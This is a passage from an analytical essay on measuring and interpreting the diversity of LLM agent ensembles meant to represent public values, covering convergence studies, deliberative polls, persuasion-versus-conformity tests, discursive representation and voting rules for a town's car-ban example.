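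This loss is small, about 4 to 6 percent of what single-backbone systems scored when their agents answered alone. Even the best of these systems started about 8 points below the human reference, so most of the gap in diversity existed before the agents interacted.

Xu and colleagues give no interval for the average loss. If each system's score were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, all six would fall only once in 64 times, so the direction is probably real. The cause is less certain, because seeing a list of other agents' answers might just make an agent's own answer less random. In the test with five Chinese agents, random variation alone produced a score of 8.6 on the median backbone. Because random and lasting differences add as squares, removing all of that randomness would lower a score of 30 to 28.7, a fall of 1.3 points. Reduced randomness could therefore explain the whole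 average loss, but only if nearly all the randomness disappeared, which seems unlikely. Asking every agent 20 times before and after the exchange would show whether it does.

Alignment generally rose after the first round, but by much less than diversity fell, and it showed no clear trend over five rounds. An agent can become more accurate just by copying others. If the Mexican agent happens to start with an unusually extreme answer, moving towards the other four agents will often also bring it closer to the real Mexican answer.

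### Agents that write rules together

Huang and colleagues gave their agents much more freedom. Communities of 4, 10 or 30 agents, all running on Llama 3.1 70B, spent 25 rounds in a "digital cocktail party", where agents invited one another to private conversations. Each agent then proposed two rules for the community. Some communities shared one broad value orientation, such as conservation or self-enhancement, others had a balanced mix, and control communities received no values. The researchers also varied whether agents were given one value or two neighbouring ones.

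The agents partly chose who would hear whom. Those with a single value mostly talked to agents with similar values and formed tight clusters with few links between them, like the separate rooms in the town example. Agents with two values also formed clusters, but those whose values overlapped linked the clusters. So agents with different values may have little contact in a mixed community unless the designer arranges it.

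The researchers sorted the proposed rules into three types named after political philosophers. Rousseauian rules stress inclusion and social harmony, Lockean rules protect individual rights and fair procedure, and Hobbesian rules establish order and hierarchy. In the control communities, where agents had no assigned values, nearly 90 percent of the rules were Rousseauian. When agents were assigned values, 80.3 percent were Rousseauian and 15.7 percent Lockean. If the remaining 4 percent were Hobbesian, the effective number of rule types was 1.8 out of three, compared with 1.4 or 1.5 in the control communities.

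Assigned values made the rules somewhat more varied, but agents with very different values still mostly proposed the same type of rule. Even agents devoted to hedonism mainly favoured Rousseauian rules. We can't attribute this similarity to the conversations, because the researchers didn't ask for rules before the agents talked, and the backbone model might have written the same ones then.

Huang and colleagues also conclude that diversity makes agents' values more stable, but that extreme diversity causes instability. They surveyed the agents' values every five rounds but report no figures for stability, so the conclusion is only a hypothesis for now. It would be important if it held, because agents with stable values would not converge.

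### When a small change in the mix changes the outcome

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how common a value has to be before it affects a whole community. In their simulation, CIVA, 25 GPT-4o agents live in a community with three factories. Each day an agent exchanges messages and chooses an action, such as working, exploring, giving resources away or attacking another agent. An agent that runs out of resources is removed. The researchers used prompts to strengthen or weaken one of Schwartz's ten values in 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the agents, and measured how much of the population survived over time.

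Weakening benevolence in every agent soon made the population collapse, while making agents value power more kept it small. Surprisingly, communities survived better when their agents cared less about tradition. Survival often changed abruptly, for example when about 25 percent of agents had weakened benevolence or when about 75 percent valued power more. A community of unmodified agents could shrink by about 19 members from its stable size before it tipped towards collapse, but one with weakened benevolence could shrink by only about five.

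Blau's index gives a community the same score whether 25 percent or 75 percent of its agents have strengthened benevolence, even though survival generally improved as benevolence became more common.

The study doesn't show that interaction makes values more alike, because the prompts set each agent's values and the researchers tracked what happened to the community. They also point out that their world is deliberately harsh. Benevolence matters a great deal where agents starve without help, but it may matter less to a group discussing a parking policy.

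### Losing ideas without losing values

A group's arguments can become less varied while its members' values stay the same. Suppose five agents oppose closing the town centre to traffic, each initially for a different reason, such as deliveries, disabled drivers or the cost of new signs. If they all end up talking about deliveries, their survey answers won't change, but the council will hear one objection instead of five.

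*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of loss with research proposals. Groups of agents, mostly on DeepSeek-V3, discussed a topic, and an editor agent turned each discussion into one proposal. The researchers ran 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics for every type of group and measured how varied the proposals were. In a check with five human experts, the Vendi score matched their judgements of which set was more diverse in 87 percent of comparisons.

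Groups of early-career researchers with no leader had the highest Vendi score, 8.08, and groups of experts from different fields had the lowest, 4.65. A language model rated the experts' proposals slightly higher for quality, at 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to agents deferring to senior colleagues. But groups whose agents had no roles at all produced proposals about as tightly clustered as those of groups with a senior leader. Deference can't explain that, so the junior personas may have added variety instead of the leaders removing it. When all agents spoke as equals, senior personas produced more variety than junior ones, so a persona's effect seems to depend on the group's structure.

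Adding agents barely increased diversity. The ratios that Chen and colleagues report imply a Vendi score of about 3.1 for groups of three and 3.3 for groups of seven, a gain of about a fifth of one distinct idea.

The order of events mattered more. Groups started with the most variety when agents wrote down their ideas alone before the discussion. Splitting the agents into subgroups increased variety midway through and made criticism last longer. Both methods protect independence and would be easy to try with values, although the experiment doesn't show that they would work there.

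Ideas spread out around a stable centre over the course of a discussion, but separate discussions tended to produce similar proposals. A designer who watched only one discussion might conclude that interaction was broadening the group's thinking, and would need to run the group again to notice that its proposals were similar each time.

### A thousand rounds of conversation

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let groups of three agents talk for 1,000 rounds with no topic or task. All the agents in a group used the same model. The researchers tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, and ran each three times. They converted the text into numerical representations to compare its meaning at different stages.

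The conversations moved away from their starting point at first and then levelled off. The normalised Vendi score, which divides the effective number of meanings by the number of pieces of text, fell by 0.020 from the early to the late phase (95 percent interval −0.038 to −0.003). The agents kept using new words, but a running total of distinct words can overstate variety because it never falls, even when words drop out of use. Many of the rare words from the early rounds disappeared from later ones.

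The researchers call the fall of 0.020 a collapse, but it is small on a scale that ends at 1. They found a larger difference when they compared 20,000 tokens of discussion (a token is a word or part of a word) from agents and people who started with the same six Reddit questions. The human discussions had a normalised Vendi score of 0.562, and the agents' discussions scored 0.249. That gap is about 15 times as large as the change over 1,000 rounds, though the researchers divided the text differently for the two measurements. As with the survey answers, most of the agents' lower diversity seems to come from the models themselves rather than from long exposure to one another.

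An agent that talked only to itself for 200 rounds showed similar early movement and then levelled off, which also supports this reading. Kong and colleagues accept that the effect may not require interaction between agents.

None of the 13 remedies tested reliably broadened the conversation. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 multiplied one model's vocabulary by 36, but much of the text at that setting was barely coherent, and its meaning moved less from the starting point. Mixing models didn't reliably help, and neither did personas based on the biographies of three well-known scholars. However, most tests used only three runs per model, so they could have missed a moderate improvement.

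None of this measures values directly. The nearest evidence is a comparison of the language in early and late rounds along cultural dimensions. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna drifted towards collectivist language, while GPT-4-mini and Phi-4 drifted towards individualist language. If values followed the same pattern, agents on one backbone would drift together while agents on different backbones drifted apart. Nobody has shown that values do follow it, and the models ran in separate groups, so we don't know what would happen if they talked to each other.

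Of these experiments, only the one by Xu and colleagues measured the same agents' stated values before and after an exchange and found that those values had become more alike. The others found a narrower range of ideas or topics, or a different outcome for the group.

### People change their minds too

An ensemble that changes after discussion may still resemble people, whose views can also change. The best evidence for this comes from deliberative polls, in which a representative sample answers a questionnaire, discusses the issues and then answers again. In NORC's *America in One Room*, 523 registered voters met over a weekend in September 2019 to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy.

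According to Stanford News (2021), participants rated 49 proposals, and Democrats and Republicans were extremely polarised on 26 of them. After the weekend, the parties had moved closer on 22 of those 26, by a statistically significant amount on 19. Differences selected for being extreme tend to narrow when measured again, because they are partly due to chance. But the opinions of 844 surveyed voters who stayed at home changed little, so chance is unlikely to explain the result.

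Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, also found that participants came to dislike the other party much less. They contrast their results with earlier research, which suggested that discussion would drive the parties apart. However, the changes may not last. According to the teaching site PolicyEd, participants eventually returned to their old views, although they remained more likely to take part in civil society.

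The gap between parties can shrink while people's opinions become more diverse. Suppose there are equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and every Democrat starts at 3 on a scale from 0 to 10 and every Republican at 7. If half of each party then moves to 0 and the other half to 10, the gap between the party averages falls from 4 to 0, but the average distance between two randomly chosen people rises from 2 to 5.

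In one case, published figures suggest that deliberation made opinion more evenly divided. Stanford CDDRL's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues* describes a later America in One Room event about reforms to American democracy. The share of participants who were dissatisfied fell 18 points, from 72 to 54 percent. If we count people only as dissatisfied or not, the chance that two random participants disagreed rose from 40 to 50 percent. Dissatisfaction fell much more among Republicans (31 points) than among Democrats (11 points). One question can't establish a pattern, but it shows that we can't assume human discussion reduces diversity.

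### Comparing agents with people after discussion

The right human reference group depends on what the ensemble is supposed to represent. If it represents the public as it is, its answers after discussion should still match those of people who haven't deliberated, and any movement away from those answers is an error. If it is meant to predict what a citizens' panel would conclude, the reference group should be people who have deliberated on the same question.

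To compare the amount of convergence, we can calculate the share of diversity that remains:

retention = D(after) / D(before)

A system whose diversity falls from 30 to 28.7 has a retention of 0.96. If a matching group of people had a retention of 0.90, the agents would have converged too little. Using a ratio also accounts for agents usually starting with less diversity than people. Both groups need controls so that researchers can subtract changes that would have happened without interaction.

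Retention does not measure which answer a group moves towards. People might gather around "at weekends" and agents around "never" and still have the same retention. Researchers should therefore also compare the two final distributions, for example with total variation distance.

The existing experiments don't allow this comparison, as the table shows.

| | Xu and colleagues' agents | America in One Room, 2019 |
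|---|---|---|
| Participants | Five agents, one per country | 523 American voters |
| Exchange | Each sees the others' answers, without reasons | A weekend of discussion |
| Questions | General values | Specific policies |
| Measure | Average distance between agents | Gap between two parties |
| Control group | None | 844 voters who stayed at home |
| Result | Average loss of 1.27 points out of 100 | Parties closer on 22 of 26 polarised proposals |

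Research on people who learn one another's judgements is a closer human parallel to the agents' experiment. Chen and colleagues cite work by Lorenz and colleagues showing that this kind of social influence undermines the "wisdom of crowds", the accuracy that groups gain when people judge independently. People, too, can be influenced without a proper discussion. But accuracy matters mainly for questions of fact, and most questions about values have no correct answer.

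Researchers could compare agents and people directly using a deliberative poll that recorded each person's answers before and after discussion. They could build one agent per participant from the first questionnaire, put the agents into the same discussion groups with the same information, and ask the questions again. They could then compare retention and final distributions on identical questions, and check whether the agents that changed their answers matched the people who changed theirs.

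### Persuasion or conformity

Whether convergence is a fault also depends on why agents change their answers. An agent may be persuaded by a reason, or it may conform because other agents gave a different answer. Deliberation is supposed to produce persuasion. Conformity makes agreement among many agents look like evidence for an answer, when it may reflect only which answer was most common at the start.

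Xu and colleagues' agents saw no arguments, so they can't have been persuaded by any. The other agents' answers also gave them little reason to change their own. The Brazilian agent's task, for example, was to give the typical Brazilian answer, and a Nigerian agent's answer is poor evidence about that. Any real change in their answers is therefore more likely to come from conformity, or from a simple tendency to repeat numbers in the prompt.

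The tests in the table could separate persuasion from conformity in agents that do exchange arguments.

| Test | Expected result under persuasion | Expected result under conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Change how many agents give an answer, without reasons | Little effect | More agents cause more movement |
| Replace a relevant argument with an irrelevant one of the same length | Movement mostly disappears | Movement stays about the same |
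| Present the argument without saying who or how many agents support it | Movement remains | Movement mostly disappears |
| Ask a new question to which the same argument applies | The new answer changes too | The new answer hardly changes |

The last test is probably the most useful, because an agent can't pass it by copying. If an agent drops its support for closing the centre after hearing about disabled drivers, it should also become more willing to exempt them from parking charges. An agent that only followed the majority has no reason to change its answer about parking.

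A private vote is a common test for conformity in people, because someone who only pretended to agree may return to their real view once nobody is watching. The test works less well for agents. If researchers clear an agent's conversation and it has no other memory, they remove the arguments along with the social pressure, so the agent will return to its first answer whether or not it was persuaded. They could instead keep the arguments in the prompt but remove the names and the vote count, as in the third test.

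The steering experiment by Kong and colleagues gives a little evidence against conformity as a general explanation. They altered a model's internal activity, which reduced its bias towards compliance by 58 percent, but the range of topics in its conversations still narrowed. Agents could still conform when they state their values, though.

Persuasion can also be a fault in an ensemble that represents different people. If the cyclists' agent and the shopkeepers' agent run on the same underlying model, an argument may persuade both agents even though real shopkeepers would reject it. Researchers could check for this by showing the argument to real cyclists and shopkeepers and comparing how much each group's views change with how much its agent's views do.

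## Which definition suits which use

The right measure of diversity depends on what the council wants from the agents, and so does whether it matters that one argument sways both the cyclists' agent and the shopkeepers' agent. If the council wants to predict next month's survey, the agents shouldn't talk to each other at all. If it wants to hear every serious objection to a car ban, their eventual agreement does little harm, as long as one of them raised each objection first. The table shows the scores of the four ensembles on the town's question.

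| Ensemble | Average distance | Effective number (q = 1) | Total variation from the town | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 0.32 | 3.13 | 0 | 100% |
| Balanced | 0.44 | 4 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Two-camp | 0.53 | 2 | 0.45 | 50% |
| Identical samplers | 0 | 3.13 | 0 | 90% on average |

The distances compare the agents' answer distributions, so the distance between the identical samplers is 0. The samplers' coverage is for a single round in which each agent gives one answer.

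The two-camp ensemble has the highest average distance and the worst result in every other column. The balanced ensemble has the highest effective number and ties with the mirror on coverage, while the mirror ties with the samplers on total variation. If the columns were averaged into one grade, the winner would depend on how much each column counted. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga warn that teams that don't connect their measure to a concept of diversity may build something other than what they intended, and may draw false conclusions about how diversity affects accuracy or fairness.

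### Forecasting a survey

An ensemble used for forecasting needs to hold each view in the same proportion as the population. Suppose the council plans a referendum on closing the centre at least every weekend. Eighty percent of residents want this, and the mirror predicts 80 percent. The balanced and two-camp ensembles both predict 50 percent, so anyone who chose an ensemble for its effective number or its average distance would wrongly expect a tie.

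If the council wants to predict support for a package, such as a closure plus a higher local tax to pay for buses, the ensemble must also match the share of people who support both measures.

The identical samplers are as good as the mirror for a single forecast, provided there are enough of them. They are unsuitable for a panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly to see who changes their mind, because about 64 percent of them would give a different answer the second time even if nothing had happened in the town. A panel survey therefore needs lasting differences between agents as well as a good match to the town.

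Some forecasts have no human distribution to match. *Persona Generators* argues that matching known proportions is the wrong goal for speculative questions, such as how society would respond to a new technology. For such questions, an ensemble can list possible reactions, but its percentages are guesses.

### Testing a product

Proportional ensembles are poor at finding rare failures. Suppose one resident in 200 has a foreign-registered car and no smartphone, and the town's new parking system locks such people out. A test with 100 personas drawn in realistic proportions would include no such resident 61 percent of the time, and the council would then launch a faulty system. A single persona would be enough if the testers deliberately looked for unusual users.

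Average distance isn't a good substitute for coverage, because the person who can't park may be ordinary in every respect but two.

Testers make the opposite mistake when they treat the failure rate in an ensemble built for coverage as the population's failure rate. If the system locks out five of 25 deliberately unusual personas, and each of the five represents a different 0.5 percent of residents, it would lock out 2.5 percent of residents, not 20 percent.

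Validity matters less in testing than in a survey. A persona that resembles no real person wastes some of the testers' time, but any faults they find with it are still real.

### Supporting a deliberation

A deliberation needs every serious argument, which means high coverage, and the people listening need to know that the arguments are real, which means high validity. The best-developed case for ignoring headcounts comes from political theory. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008), in *Discursive Representation*, propose that assemblies represent discourses instead of persons. A discourse is a shared way of making sense of an issue. It includes assumptions about what exists, who can act, what motivates them and how they relate to one another, along with typical metaphors. On crime, for example, they distinguish four:

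| What the discourse stresses | Response it favours |
|---|---|
| The psychopathology of criminals | Retribution |
| Crime as a rational choice | Deterrence |
| The social causes of crime | Social policy |
| The social dislocation of individual offenders | Restorative justice |

Their main argument is that criticism improves a policy whether one person or a million people would make it, so an assembly needs to include each line of criticism, but not in proportion to its supporters. Proportional seats may even do harm. They cite Cass Sunstein's work on group polarisation, which found that a group that starts out leaning one way tends to become more extreme in the same direction. Strong representation of the opposing discourses checks this tendency, which isn't inevitable, since the parties in America in One Room moved closer together. They also cite an experiment by Weaver and colleagues in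 which the weight of a message depended more on how often people heard it than on how many people said it. If language models react similarly, the mirror's ten agents for "every day" would gain influence just by repeating one another.

Dryzek and Niemeyer add that one person can hold several discourses. They imagine a government employee who prefers one party on moral grounds but votes for its rival to protect his job. His vote expresses only his fear for his job, whereas an assembly that represents discourses could consider both that fear and his moral view.

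To fill a Chamber of Discourses, the organisers could use Q methodology. Several hundred people each rank 35 to 60 statements about the issue from "most agree" to "most disagree". Factor analysis then finds the typical rankings, which serve as the discourses, and shows how strongly each person's ranking correlates with each of them. The about 15 to 20 people with the highest correlations become the representatives.

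Selecting people by demographics can miss which views they share, as a study of Russia in the late 1990s shows. It found three discourses, one of which favoured economic development under a disciplined autocracy. The two people who best represented that discourse were a student and a construction worker who claimed not to care about politics. Selecting by age and occupation would not have paired them. Similarly, an ensemble of demographic personas can include every age and job and still miss some arguments. A designer could instead write one agent for each discourse and have the agents rank the same statements that the people ranked. An agent fails if its ranking matches the wrong discourse or none.

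The main objection is that a discourse can't authorise anyone to speak for it. *What kind of power can citizens exercise beyond the state* counts political power as democratically legitimate only to the extent that, among other things, citizens can authorise their representatives and hold them accountable. Dryzek and Niemeyer accept that their method seems to replace a political process with social science, and that it could empower unaccountable researchers. As one check, they suggest using several methods to identify the discourses, which would reduce errors but wouldn't authorise anyone to represent them.

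The objection is stronger against agents, because a citizen whom researchers pick for a chamber can refuse, complain about the label or change her mind for reasons of her own, while an agent has only the instructions its designer wrote. How much the objection matters depends on what the group does. A group needs authorisation if it votes on something that binds people, but not if it only supplies arguments, since nobody needs a mandate to point out that a car ban would stop deliveries.

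Dryzek and Niemeyer's argument also conflicts with a strict demand for validity. They note that a group may benefit from a viewpoint that nobody holds, as the Catholic Church did when a "Devil's Advocate" argued against proposed saints. An organiser can include an agent with such a viewpoint but should label it, so that councillors don't assume that some residents think that way.

### A statement that every faction recognises

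Some deliberations are supposed to end in a single text. One example is a bridging statement, which is meant to express a divided group's position in words that every faction recognises as partly its own. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested whether agents could write such statements for Swiss political parties.

The agents represented 138 lawmakers from six parties, and each drew on a structured record of its lawmaker's votes, speeches and documents from 2003 to 2023. The test used 12 legislative projects that went to a popular vote from 2024 onwards. For each project, another language model, acting as mediator, read the positions of one party's agents and wrote four candidate statements of at most 200 tokens. The agents rated the statements and explained what was missing or distorted, and the mediator revised them, for five rounds in all. Gudiño-Rosero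 sorted the lawmakers into factions by their voting records and counted a faction as covered if its agents rated a statement at least 3.75 out of 5 on average, a rule adapted from OvertonBench. The same agents also rated the party's own press release.

The table shows the number of projects on which the final statements clearly covered more factions than the press release did. Because the agents might misjudge their lawmakers' views, Gudiño-Rosero repeated the test with ratings based on what the lawmakers said in parliament about the same projects. The last column shows how closely the two kinds of rating agreed about the press releases.

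| Party | Better coverage, agents' ratings | Better coverage, speech-based ratings | Correlation of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 | 0.54 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 0.43 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 | 0.25 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 | 0.22 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 | not reported |

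The statements did better in 47 of 62 cases by the agents' ratings and in 29 of 42 by the speech-based ratings. On a proposed climate fund, for instance, The Centre objected in its press release mainly to the cost and to overlap with existing programmes. The generated statement also opposed the fund, but added concerns about centralisation and the burden on cantons and households.

The comparison is biased towards the generated statements, however. The mediator had five rounds of feedback from the same agents that scored the result, while the parties wrote their press releases without feedback. Press releases also have other purposes, such as projecting unity. No lawmaker rated any of the texts, and even the speech-based ratings came from a language model that had read the speeches. The low correlation for The Centre also casts doubt on one of the best results in the table.

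Coverage also depended on the mediator. It was lower in all three parties tested when the agents wrote the statements without one. Starting with a separate mediator for each faction improved coverage for the Greens and The Centre but lowered it for the other parties tested.

A statement can also cover every faction while hiding their disagreement from voters. Gudiño-Rosero suggests that future statements list the points on which a party's representatives differ. This would be better for a council too, because it needs to know where residents disagree as well as what they can all accept.

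### Serving individual users

A shopkeeper who asks for help with a letter against the closure needs a steerable system that is accurate for her own group, not just on average. A representative system, which takes positions as often as residents do, would argue for "never" one time in twenty and for some kind of closure the other nineteen. A system that always presented every view would give her four letters, three of them in favor of closure.

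Sorensen and colleagues list writing assistance, creative work and mental health support as uses of steerable pluralism. They list advice under Overton pluralism, because models often give confident but inconsistent advice that influences what people think. So if the same shopkeeper asks whether the closure is a good idea, she needs a different kind of answer. A developer who offers both services should test both abilities, because doing well at one doesn't guarantee doing well at the other.

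### Making binding decisions

If an ensemble's votes decide something, its designer has to decide how to weight each position and how to combine the votes. The balanced ensemble gets the weights wrong, because a view held by 5 percent of residents gets a quarter of the votes. If the council adopts the median position, the middle one when all the agents are ordered along the scale, the result moves a full step, from between "every day" and "at weekends" among the residents to between "at weekends" and "on a few special days" in the balanced ensemble.

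Even with the right weights, the outcome depends on the voting rule. Under plurality voting, each agent votes for one option and the option with the most votes wins. Under approval voting, an agent can support several options, such as its own position and the ones next to it.

| Ensemble | Plurality | Median | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Every day (10 of 20 votes) | Between every day and weekends | Weekends (19 of 20 approve) |
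| Balanced | Four-way tie | Between weekends and special days | Tie between weekends and special days |
| Two-camp | Tie between every day and never | Anything from every day to never | Four-way tie |

The mirror represents the town perfectly, yet it closes the centre every day under one decision rule and only at weekends under another. Plurality voting in the mirror always returns the choice of the largest group. If the same half of the town is the largest group on ten questions, it wins all ten, and the other agents have no effect on the results. Letting one randomly chosen agent decide each question would let every group win in proportion to its size, on average, but a town where 95 percent want some kind of closure would have a 5 percent chance of getting none.

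The identical samplers are unsuitable for any binding vote. Their distribution is right, but about one time in eight an option other than "every day" gets the most votes by chance, so the council could get a different decision by running the vote again.

A designer can keep the balanced ensemble's wide discussion and correct its distorted vote by weighting the agents' votes. The five agents for each position take part equally in the discussion, but each agent that starts at "every day" carries 10 percent of the final vote and each that starts at "never" carries 1 percent. An agent should keep its weight if it changes its mind, because it represents a share of the residents rather than a position.

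Real citizens' assemblies have a similar problem. Organisers usually choose members by sortition, a lottery with quotas that balance characteristics such as age, education, income and ethnicity. A lottery alone would often miss small groups in a panel of 20. Dryzek and Niemeyer point out that larger panels make discussion harder, which is why big assemblies split into groups of at most about 20. Dryzek and Niemeyer also argue that a panel balanced by quotas can still miss discourses.

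An agent ensemble can match an assembly's quotas, but it can't reproduce the lottery that gives every eligible resident a chance of a seat. People also have views that the quotas don't specify. A shopkeeper recruited to fill a quota may turn out to support the closure, but an agent told to answer as a shopkeeper will mostly express what its backbone model associates with shopkeepers. An ensemble is therefore better suited to helping an assembly prepare than to replacing it, even if its proportions are perfect.

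### What the budgeting study shows

The clearest attempt to connect diversity with decisions is the participatory budgeting experiment by Xu and colleagues. The high-diversity system spread its votes over more projects than the low-diversity one. The 13 projects included a religious heritage festival, a network of AI-assisted security cameras and language centres for immigrants. Each system's five agents voted 20 times each, choosing four projects each time, for a total of 400 approvals per system. But the two systems contained different cultures, so something about particular countries, rather than the systems' diversity, might have caused the difference.

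A better test would need only 380 ballots, 20 from each of the 19 countries. Because the agents vote alone, researchers could use these ballots to calculate the vote of every possible set of five countries. They could then check whether survey diversity predicts a broader vote across all 11,628 sets, after allowing for which countries each set contains. They could also keep the countries fixed and change the backbones, although backbones differ in other ways too.

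Even a causal effect wouldn't show that the high-diversity system makes better decisions. Xu and colleagues did not apply a rule for choosing the winners. If the four most popular projects were funded, both systems would fund four projects, however widely they spread their votes. Spreading votes widely can also leave the winners with little support. If all 400 approvals were spread evenly, each project would appear on only 31 of the 100 ballots, while in a unanimous system each winner would appear on all 100. Without a human vote on the same projects, we can't tell which system came closer to what people want.

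### What a diversity claim should state

Anyone who calls an ensemble diverse should state:

- what the ensemble is for, and why the measure fits that use;
- the questions, and how the answers became numbers;
- the reference population, the weights of its groups and the share of people whose views the designer excluded;
- whether each agent stands for one person, a typical member of a group or a whole group, and how many times it answered;
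- the score of a human sample of the same size;
- the positions that no agent holds, and the subgroup with the worst match;
- whether the agents had seen one another's answers;
- for an ensemble that decides, the voting rule and the result under at least one other rule.

For the mirror, this takes only a few sentences: "This ensemble forecasts residents' views on closing the town centre. Each of its 20 agents represents one-twentieth of residents. Each agent answered one four-option question alone, and gives the same answer every time it is asked. The total variation distance between the agents' answers and the residents' is 0, compared with an average of 0.13 for 20 residents drawn at random. The ensemble includes all four positions, and the designer excluded none. Commuters are not part of the reference population, and nobody has tested whether the match holds within subgroups or on other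 questions."
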